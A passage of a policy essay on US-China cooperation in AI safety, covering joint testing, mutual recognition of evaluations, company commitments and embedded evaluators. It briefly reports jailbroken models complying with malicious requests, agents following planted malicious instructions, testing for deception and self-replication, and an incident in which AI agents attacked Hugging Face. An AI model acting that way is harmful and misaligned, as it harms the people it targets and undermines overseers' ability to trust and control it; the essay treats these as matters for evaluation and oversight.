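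The committee's report implied that American and Chinese weapons scientists had met without proper controls, but people who knew the programme disputed this. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* says that elaborate controls were in place from the beginning, and that the programme was suspended just as it was starting to produce results. The espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, later collapsed. In a history for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, disputes the claim that China's nuclear weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft and imitation.

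Prindle and Hecker worked at laboratories that took part, and the collapse of one prosecution does not prove that nothing leaked. Still, the suspicions of members of Congress ended the exchanges despite the controls. Most of the work was hidden from the public, so its defenders had little evidence they could cite. Cooperation recovered slowly. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still urging the two governments to resume the laboratory exchanges, starting with less sensitive work. The governments did cooperate on protecting nuclear material, and opened a joint training centre for that purpose in Beijing in 2016.

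The same could happen to an AI project even if it passed every step of the screening. Its organisers can reduce the risk by publishing the code, data and meeting minutes as they go, so that a suspicious senator can have experts review them. A project that could not be this open is probably a bad first step.

### The cooperation that already exists

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers and still held that place in 2022, the last year with complete data. But American researchers wrote most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author.

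Ideas have travelled in both directions between the United States and China. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research centre in China introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and developers worldwide adopted it. An American who counts only what China learns from cooperation overlooks what the United States learns.

Three joint efforts come closer to setting an agenda. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023, and participants at the 2024 meeting in Venice identified verification as a subject for cooperation. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 grew out of a conference with researchers from both countries and lists research priorities for building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. The International AI Safety Report reviews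 the evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Its interim edition, in May 2024, involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. Bucknall and colleagues consider such reviews a good subject for cooperation between rivals because they draw on published work, although governments may press for conclusions that suit them.

These efforts are less independent of one another than they look. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has also taken part in the dialogues, helped write the Singapore Consensus, and co-authored Bucknall and colleagues' paper. One of that paper's two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the dialogues. The agreement among these efforts on verification is therefore better evidence of what one influential circle of scientists thinks than of what either government would accept.

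The governments have done far less than the scientists. Neither government's September 2026 text on the AI dialogue mentions joint research. The scientists have a list of subjects and years of experience writing papers together, but there is no official programme for them to join.

### Does publication make joint research unnecessary?

A sceptic could say that rivals get most of the benefit of each other's safety research by reading it, and the history of RLHF supports this view. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017, and no Chinese laboratory needed a joint project to learn about it.

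If the sceptic is right, joint work also leaks less than its critics fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American scientists could do some research alone and publish it, saving American laboratories two days of work and Chinese laboratories seven. The American lead would shrink by five days. If the two countries did the same research together, American laboratories would save three days and Chinese laboratories ten, so the lead would shrink by seven. Collaboration would therefore shrink the lead by only two days more than publication would. Critics who attribute all seven days to collaboration are including five that the United States would lose by publishing its own research.

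The gap between what joint work reveals and what publication reveals would be wider for research that relies on practical skill. Papers rarely describe every failed attempt or the small adjustments that make a method work, but a visitor can learn these in a week of conversation. Companies also leave much of their best work unpublished. A joint project on training methods could therefore pass on much that publication would not, which is another reason to avoid that subject.

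For safety techniques that people can write down, publication is usually a better first step than joint research. It needs no visas, shared machines or agreement from the other side, and the government that publishes can choose what to reveal. It also fits Osgood's advice to announce a step and invite any kind of reply. Joint work would help mainly if one country's scientists had data or experience that the other country's scientists lacked. Tests of how models behave in Chinese and English are a likely example.

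Verification is different because each side has to trust the result. Soviet scientists could have read many American papers on CORRTEX and still suspected that it would give a false reading at Semipalatinsk. They needed to run their own instruments beside the American cable and compare the numbers. Similarly, Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on an American tool for checking safety scores if no Chinese engineer had helped build it or tried to break it. Joint work also helps with definitions, because a government is more likely to report an incident under a rule its own experts helped write.

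Officials who want to begin with little risk could therefore ask a small joint team to write a common definition of an AI incident, using only public documents. A second team could try to verify that an old open-weight model's test scores are genuine, while engineers from both countries are paid to try to fool the check.

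## Sharing and recognising safety tests of frontier models

Neither government can learn how dangerous its rival's newest model is by checking an old model's score. Someone has to test the new model by trying to get it to help with a weapon, break into a network or disobey its developer. The United States and China could cooperate on such tests in five ways, listed roughly in order of increasing exposure.

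| Form of cooperation | What a government hands over | What it can withdraw | What the rival could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | Scores and a description of each test | Nothing already published | A better idea of how strong the models are and where they fail |
| Exchanging methods | Test questions, software and advice | Later exchanges only | Techniques for getting more out of a model, or hazardous questions |
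| Testing the same open-weight model in parallel | Scores and records for a model that anyone can download | The rest of the exercise | A view of how skilled the testers are |
| Testing each other's closed models | Access to a model that its developer keeps on its own computers | The access, but not answers already collected | Answers for distillation, and weaknesses to exploit |
| Accepting each other's certificates | Part of the decision about which models to allow at home | Recognition, though copies of an open-weight model stay in use | A way into the market for an unsafe model |

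The order of these steps depends on the details. Two teams that run a public test on a public model reveal less than one team that explains its best methods. Accepting the other country's safety certificates need not reveal any secrets, but it comes last because a government that does so relies on its rival's honesty to keep dangerous models out of its own market.

### What testers could give away

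A model may fail at a hacking task until testers give it better instructions, suitable software and several attempts. Testers call this work elicitation. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks when asked plainly and 45 per cent after a month of elicitation (the numbers are invented). A rival that learns the second score knows that such models are more dangerous than they first appear. If it also learns how the testers reached that score, it can use the same methods to make its own models better at hacking without further training.

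But a score means little unless readers know how much effort went into the test. Testers can report the number of attempts, the hours of work and the general type of tools without disclosing the exact instructions.

The test questions can be as sensitive as the techniques. To find out whether a model could help make a biological weapon, experts write questions about the steps where amateurs usually fail, and a list of these questions with correct answers would help an amateur. Published questions also become less reliable as a test, because later models may train on them and score well from memory.

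Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposes that the two governments begin by discussing how to test for extreme risks. They could compare ways of organising red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would bar both sides from sharing specialised knowledge in fields such as biology, or explaining how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. He also wants American officials to work with the leading developers, who can help them avoid revealing trade secrets, but to remember that these companies have their own interests.

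Even harmless exchanges give each side some intelligence about the other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably read the same argument and will expect to learn as much about the United States.

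### Joint tests between friends and competitors

Before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes tested it for skill in hacking, biology and software development. The American institute found that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time, and more work to draw out the model's abilities might have raised the scores.

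The model is long out of date, but the arrangement is still instructive. OpenAI had agreed to give access, and the two governments already shared secrets far more sensitive than anything in the tests. The United States and China do not share such secrets, and no developer has agreed to give both of them access.

A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has tested models that anyone can download. Its ten founding members did not include China. In the first exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts that were missing from a document it had been given. The main lesson was that small differences in method, and in how each team had optimised the model to run on its machines,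 affected the results.

Singapore led a second exercise, in which the members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. The members used another AI model for part of the grading and found that people had to check the grading. In a third exercise, in 2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

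That summer, two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, went further and ran their own internal tests on each other's released models, after relaxing some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better.

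Neither company handed over weights or unreleased models. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety testing. The companies could therefore separate safety testing from their dispute. But either could sue the other in an American court for misusing its access, and a Chinese laboratory testing an American model would be much harder to sue.

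### Who tests frontier models in China

China has several AI testing bodies but no exact equivalent of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does the work closest to American and British testing. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It set two thresholds for each area, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one. According to Singer, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results were similar to his own company's.

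Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that helped the laboratory write its risk management framework, publishes comparisons of models from many developers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, has run rounds of safety tests on Chinese models since 2024. These tests place more emphasis on harmful content. Since early 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association has linked several of these bodies and represented them abroad, though its members do the testing.

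The tests that Chinese companies must pass are different again. Under guidance that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, developers of public chatbots should keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. A chatbot should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought not to answer. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values"; others include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks that China could easily adapt this system of pre-release review to restrict models for safety reasons. A process for submitting models already exists. But testing whether a model can design a pathogen takes different expertise from testing whether it avoids forbidden topics, and the Shanghai laboratory has more of that expertise than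 the censors do.

American officials looking for a Chinese counterpart would therefore have to choose between the scientists who do comparable work and the regulators who can stop a model's release.

### American tests of Chinese models

The United States does not need China's consent to test an open-weight Chinese model. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models by the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 tests. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted where they would encounter them.

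These are large differences, and outsiders can check the DeepSeek results because the weights are public. But anyone who downloads a model gets it without the filters that a developer puts around its own online service. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had reported results for both versions in the journal *Nature*. It rated the bare R1 model's safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and claimed a much better result with its filters switched on. To compare models fairly, evaluators have to state which version they tested, because a criminal can run the bare model at home while an ordinary customer uses the filtered one.

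CAISI also scored the models on cost, general ability and how often they repeated what it called Chinese Communist Party narratives. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof of American superiority and warned against relying on foreign AI. A Chinese reader could reasonably have taken the whole document as salesmanship, including the security findings that deserved attention. When several governments restricted DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025, Beijing had already accused them of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology.

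*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), a November editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, repeated this complaint and urged the United States not to politicise technical questions or form rival camps.

Chinese authorities also distrust American models. MacCarthy reports that they have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States monitor users. If Chinese testers have evidence of such flaws, publishing it in a form Anthropic could reproduce would support the claim better than telling users to uninstall the models.

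A government could make its evaluations of a rival's models more useful with little effort and without an agreement. It could send its findings to the developer some weeks before publication, publish the developer's reply, and report security findings separately from those on price and politics.

### The distillation dispute

Testing closed models is harder to arrange, mainly because a safety tester collects the model's answers, and a rival could use them for distillation.

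In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The White House made a broader accusation in April, and the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that it opposed the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. By September American agencies were naming six companies. MacCarthy adds that the State Department has told its embassies to warn other countries about the dangers of Chinese models.

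DeepSeek had already denied part of the charge during the review of its *Nature* paper, saying that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, although web pages in its training data contained text written by AI models. Distillation alone is not suspicious, since developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms, and outsiders have had to rely largely on the American companies' own records of who did so. A critic in Beijing might add that American developers trained their own models on a great deal of text without asking its authors.

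A safety test that asks 2,000 questions 25 times each could leak 50,000 answers. That is less than half a per cent of what Anthropic says MiniMax collected, but a third of what it says DeepSeek collected. Limiting the number of answers would reduce the risk but not remove it, since a small set of well-chosen answers can be more useful than a large random one.

The access that is most useful for safety testing also reveals the most about a model. Testers who can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers have a better chance of noticing that it is deceiving them. But that reasoning is also excellent training material for a rival, and American developers often show customers only a summary of it.

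The developer could instead run the rival's questions itself and return only the scores. This would keep its model's answers private, but the developer could cheat by substituting a safer model or training on the questions. Or both sides could trust a third party, such as Singapore's safety institute, to run the tests and report the results. The American developer would then have to believe that Singapore could keep its model's answers from China, and Chinese officials would have to trust Singapore not to favour Washington. Neither arrangement looks ready as a first step while the accusations continue.

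### What mutual recognition requires

Governments have used mutual recognition for years to spare exporters from repeating tests. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to accept each other's results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to that of their own. Members may first ask for proof that the foreign testers are competent.

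The United States and China could accept each other's safety tests without having the same safety rules. Under a 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Union, an approved European laboratory can test telecommunications equipment against American requirements, and the American regulator accepts its report. Under a similar agreement on AI, a Chinese laboratory could test a Chinese model against American rules, and each country would still decide what counted as safe.

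Recognising each other's safety tests requires rules clear enough for a foreign tester to apply. The United States has no general federal safety standard for frontier models, and the companies' own safety frameworks differ in what they measure and the thresholds they set. An American regulator would gain little from a certificate showing that a chatbot refuses 95 per cent of forbidden questions in Chinese. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body write standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors test every model against them, including open-weight Chinese models. Washington could enforce the scheme by requiring cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to host foreign models only if they had passed.

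Someone also has to vouch for the testers. In ordinary trade, an accreditation body inspects a laboratory's staff, equipment and records. It also expects the laboratory to join comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same sample, so that consistent errors at any one of them can be found and corrected. AI testing has barely begun to work this way. The safety institutes ran such a comparison with Llama, and their teams found that they still had to learn how to get matching results.

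The third requirement is a remedy for false results. Each government needs the right to repeat a test, to stop recognising a laboratory that got a result wrong, and to keep a product off its market in the meantime. Since 2017, an arrangement has let American and Chinese aviation regulators rely on some of each other's work when approving aircraft. China still grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after a second fatal crash in March 2019, two days before the American regulator did.

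A government can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, whereas it can ground an aeroplane. MacCarthy's rule for hosting sites would stop only new downloads, and only from sites that obeyed it. Singer points out that models also change after release in ways that cars do not, because developers update them and users discover new abilities. A certificate should therefore apply to one exact version and expire after a set time.

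Recognition has been slow even between allies. The 1998 transatlantic agreement also covered inspections of medicine factories, but that part did not work until the two sides rewrote it in 2017, and the American regulator did not finish approving the inspectorates of all the EU's members until 2019. Recognition would also save less work for AI than for radios or medicines. There are thousands of types of radio but only a few new frontier models a year, so a government could test every open-weight one itself. Recognition would save the most work with closed models, but those are the models neither side wants the other to access.

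MacCarthy's best argument for starting anyway is that he expects each country to end up banning the other's models if there are no security guarantees. He cites the analyst Paul Kedrosky's estimate that Chinese open models have more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A ban would hurt many American firms. But this is an argument for some trusted way of testing Chinese models, and CAISI could test them without recognising any Chinese certificates.

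### What Washington and Beijing have said

Washington has been more specific than Beijing. The Straits Times reported that Bessent, in his speech of 10 November, spoke of exchanging "best practices" for testing models before release. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) described his hope to Chinese readers as an exchange of testing *guifan*, a word that can mean norms or specifications. Norms sound more binding than practices, so the two governments may already have slightly different ideas of what would be exchanged.

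Beijing has not publicly taken up the offer. At the dinner where Bessent spoke, Ambassador Xie Feng called for wider cooperation in technology, among other fields, and for managing differences. The China Daily editorial two days later welcomed dialogue to prevent misuse, but said the United States was contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* quotes Xi's appeal in Shenzhen for joint work against AI security risks, but includes nothing from him about testing.

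Bessent did not mention testing when he described the results of the summit the next day. He called Chinese AI models "dangerous", said that attackers were using them, and described America's technological lead as the best defence, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. An official who believes this has good reason to want better tests of Chinese models, but perhaps less reason to show China how Americans test their own.

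The two presidents may simply have left the subject for the officials' talks planned for 27 November. The trade negotiators leading these talks can agree that testing is a good idea, but they would have to bring in people who run tests before exchanging anything useful.

President Trump's position allows for this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that when he promised in Shenzhen to block "globalist" regulation, he also said that super intelligence had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Comparing test methods is one way to watch it, but a neutral body with power over what American companies may sell would be much harder to reconcile with his promise.

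### A first test that both could run

The two countries could start by running the same harmless test on the same open-weight model. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be suitable teams. The model should be an old one from a company in a third country, such as France's Mistral, because testing DeepSeek or Llama would look like passing judgment on one side's technology.

For the test, the teams could write 1,000 questions about short public documents, half in English and half in Chinese. Some questions would have no answer in the document, and the model should say so instead of inventing one. Invented answers matter to anyone who uses a chatbot to summarise intelligence reports, and the questions would not help an attacker.

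The exercise would go as follows:

1. The teams publish the questions, the grading rule and the settings, including how much randomness the model may use and whether its weights are compressed to run faster.
2. Each team downloads the model and compares its digital fingerprint with the other's, to make sure that both have the same file.
3. Each team runs the test alone, then publishes a fingerprint of its results before seeing the other's, so that neither can quietly adjust its score.
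4. They exchange every answer and grade, and look into the differences.
5. They publish everything, including the mistakes.

Suppose the American team reports a score of 78 per cent and the Chinese team 74 per cent. From the totals alone, nobody can tell whether four points matter. The individual questions are more informative. In this invented example, they turn out like this:

| | Chinese team marked the answer correct | Chinese team marked it wrong |
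|---|---|---|
| **American team marked the answer correct** | 720 | 60 |
| **American team marked it wrong** | 20 | 200 |

The teams disagree on 80 questions. If the disagreements were due to chance alone, they should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about three times in a hundred, and a split of 60 to 20 would almost never occur. The two teams' methods must differ in some way.

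They read the 80 pairs of answers and find that 45 of the 60 are in Chinese. The American team's grading program passed these 45, but the Chinese team's graders noticed that the answers added small facts missing from the documents. Both teams accept the stricter reading and count the 45 answers as wrong. The American score falls to 73.5 per cent, half a point below the Chinese one. The remaining disagreements split 15 to 20, a difference that chance can easily explain.

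The American team has learned that its program grades Chinese text badly, a fault that would also have distorted its tests of Chinese models. The Chinese team might discover a similar problem with English. Each team has revealed a little about its skill but nothing about its country's best models. Either side could stop at any point and lose some staff time and a small amount of computing.

Anyone with the published files could rerun the test, so neither team could hide a false score for long. The exercise is therefore a poor test of honesty. It would not show whether China tests its closed models properly or whether an American company reports everything it finds. This limitation may become more serious, since MacCarthy says China is moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed.

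Even friendly institutes had trouble getting matching results from one public model. American and Chinese officials could hardly rely on each other's tests of a secret model until their testers had got matching results from a public one. The exercise is therefore worthwhile, even if a sceptic might call it too trivial for two great powers. Trump and Xi could announce it in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. It would commit them to much less than the "grand bargain" that Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times, considers very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

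If the scores match, the teams could repeat the exercise with 100 unpublished questions from each side. A model that did much worse on these may have been trained on the public questions, and the teams would have to discount its score on the public questions. Neither side could use the questions it shared as a secret test again, so each should write new ones for the exercise and keep its best questions private.

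## Using company commitments such as those made at Seoul in 2024

Matching test scores would slow a developer down only if it had promised to hold back a model that scored badly. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen AI companies, including one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, made that kind of promise.

### What the companies promised

The text of AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, sets out a procedure for each company to follow:

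1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds in advance at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain them with specific examples.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. Continue developing or deploying a model only if the remaining risk is below them. "In the extreme", do not develop or deploy it at all.
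5. Publish all this as a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

A company might decide, for example, that a model able to break into a hospital's network without human help would be intolerably dangerous. It would test each new model for that ability. If a model had it, the company would add safeguards, such as refusing hacking requests and watching for suspicious users, and then judge whether the remaining danger still crossed the threshold. If no safeguard was good enough, the company would have to stop developing or deploying the model.

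The company makes all of these judgements itself, and it may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this exempts a laboratory six months behind the leader, so the commitments would bind only American companies for as long as the Americans were ahead of the Chinese. Several companies well behind the frontier signed anyway, so they presumably read the definition more loosely.

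Two less noticed sentences in the Seoul commitments could matter more to diplomats. Companies should set their thresholds with input from their home governments where appropriate, and the thresholds should align with any relevant international agreement those governments have joined. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit the hacking ability of AI models, the companies that signed would already have promised to respect that limit.

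### The Chinese signatories

Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original list. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that Britain added more organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported a significant increase in Chinese names that day, including MiniMax. The other Chinese newcomer was 01.AI. The update shows only that both had joined by then.

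The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, all missed the deadline for publishing a framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by March 2025 had published frameworks, including nine of the eleven American signatories but none of the Chinese ones. It is unclear whether any of the three has published one since.

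Without a framework, outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its commitments. Anyone can download Zhipu's or MiniMax's open-weight models and measure how well they hack, but a high score doesn't show a breach if the company never said what score would be too high. A framework is especially important for these companies because they can't recall a model once its weights are public.

In January 2025, less than eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the company, alleging that it had helped to modernise China's armed forces. The two matters were separate, and the allegation may be right. But other Chinese companies considering a safety pledge could see that signing first had earned Zhipu no goodwill in Washington.

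### The domestic pledge of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies signed their own pledge in December 2024. It came from the AI Industry Alliance, which is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research body. The signatories included Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business and arms of two state-owned telephone companies. Moonshot AI did not sign this pledge or the Seoul commitments.

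AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the Chinese pledge closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. The wording in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) only partly supports this.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set them for severe risks and explain how | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
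| Holding back a model | Required if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Throughout a model's life, with outside results considered as appropriate | Before each release or update, with attention to fields such as health care, finance and law |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Name a leader and set up a specialised team |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights | Protect data and infrastructure, and prepare to respond to security incidents |
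| Open-weight models | Not mentioned separately | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Publication | A framework, by February 2025 | Safety measures and the model's limitations, with no deadline |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain how outsiders take part, and share more with the home government | "Oversight of all stakeholders" |

The two texts are similar on organisation and testing, and the Chinese one is stronger on preparing for security incidents, but it lacks the Seoul text's promise to stop. A company could define a baseline, find that its model had crossed it, report this and still release the model without breaking the Chinese pledge. The Chinese text is therefore mainly a promise of good management, whereas the Seoul text is a loose restraint measure.

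In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signers published accounts of how they had carried out the pledge. These self-reports show what each firm claims to do but are weak evidence that it does so.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines, published the same month, are closer to the Seoul commitments, but the laboratory cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Zhipu or MiniMax could adopt the red lines as their own thresholds, which would be quicker than writing new ones and would give outsiders a standard to check the companies against.

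Chinese regulators also do not have to rely on promises alone, because providers must register public chatbots and image generators with the government. By the end of 2024, providers had registered 302 systems, according to aisafetychina's *AI Safety in China*.

### How well American companies have kept their word

American signatories did much better at publishing frameworks, and California has since made part of the commitment mandatory. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not specify when they must stop.

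A company can publish a framework without being careful. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and a different panel might have graded less harshly. But two of the three companies that failed, xAI and Mistral, had signed at Seoul, so a rival government can learn very little from a signature alone.

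Anthropic's change of policy is more troubling because the company had gone further than most. In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios reported that it rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

It is debatable whether this also breached the Seoul commitments. Anthropic could point to the sentence that lets a company change its approach if it explains why. A critic could answer that changing the approach doesn't release a company from its promise not to develop a model whose dangers it can't control. The signatories created no body to settle the question, and nobody can expel a company.

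A company that promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do accepts the worst outcome in the race, in which it holds back while others continue. It will be more tempted to withdraw the promise as the time to keep it approaches. A promise to hold back a certain kind of model as long as named competitors do the same might last longer. Unlike an unconditional promise, it would also give those competitors a reason to join. American companies would need legal advice first, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell.

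The pledge was also a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. Six months after dropping it, the company paused some of its riskier training anyway, for its own security reasons. A Chinese analyst relying on the written policy would have expected the pledge to last and, once it was dropped, would have expected no pause.

### Anthropic moves and OpenAI replies

The clearest example of one company matching another's commitment concerned outside scrutiny. On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in an essay to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they could watch models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.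 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to match the offer.

This resembled Osgood's scheme in that Amodei publicly announced a limited step without waiting for a competitor to agree, and Altman answered voluntarily. The promises were harder to carry out. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

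Anthropic gave METR access on 15 October, 33 days after the essay. OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. The terms of three of the arrangements show how much the two companies' approaches differ.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
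|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Two reports, after redactions; remarks by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Transluce controls its report, after redactions, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

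The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, who quotes Apollo's terms. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

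OpenAI reciprocated, but with a smaller step than it had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney von Arx of Nightingale complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed from its safety staff, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says both sides intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the shortfall may be temporary.

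Anthropic's programme also has gaps. Its first partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

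It is also hard to know how far Anthropic's move caused OpenAI's. The speed of Altman's reply suggests that the essay prompted the pledge. By the time OpenAI acted on the pledge, though, six American companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included outside assessment, and OpenAI cited that accord as a reason for its programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California was also suing OpenAI. The company might have admitted some assessors even if Anthropic had done nothing.

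Even complete access would not guarantee a reliable assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood said that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

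### Could a Chinese company join in?

It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has answered Amodei's offer. A developer that wanted to do so would probably not admit METR, an American organisation, to its offices. It could instead invite a team from the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI, which already test Chinese models. American readers would then ask whether that team was free to publish unfavourable findings.

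OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo and Transluce allow both assessors to tell the public what they could not examine and how redactions affected their conclusions. A Chinese company could easily give its assessors the same right without revealing anything about its models. A report that listed the requests the company had refused would be more believable than one that claimed full access and found no faults.

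The American exchange was subject to scrutiny that an exchange between the United States and China would lack. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same staff and customers, and the same reporters cover both. When OpenAI's terms fell short, former employees and rival experts pointed it out within days. A Chinese engineer who publicly accused an employer of breaking a safety promise to foreigners would take a much greater risk, so a broken Chinese pledge might go unnoticed for longer.

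### What company pledges can do between governments

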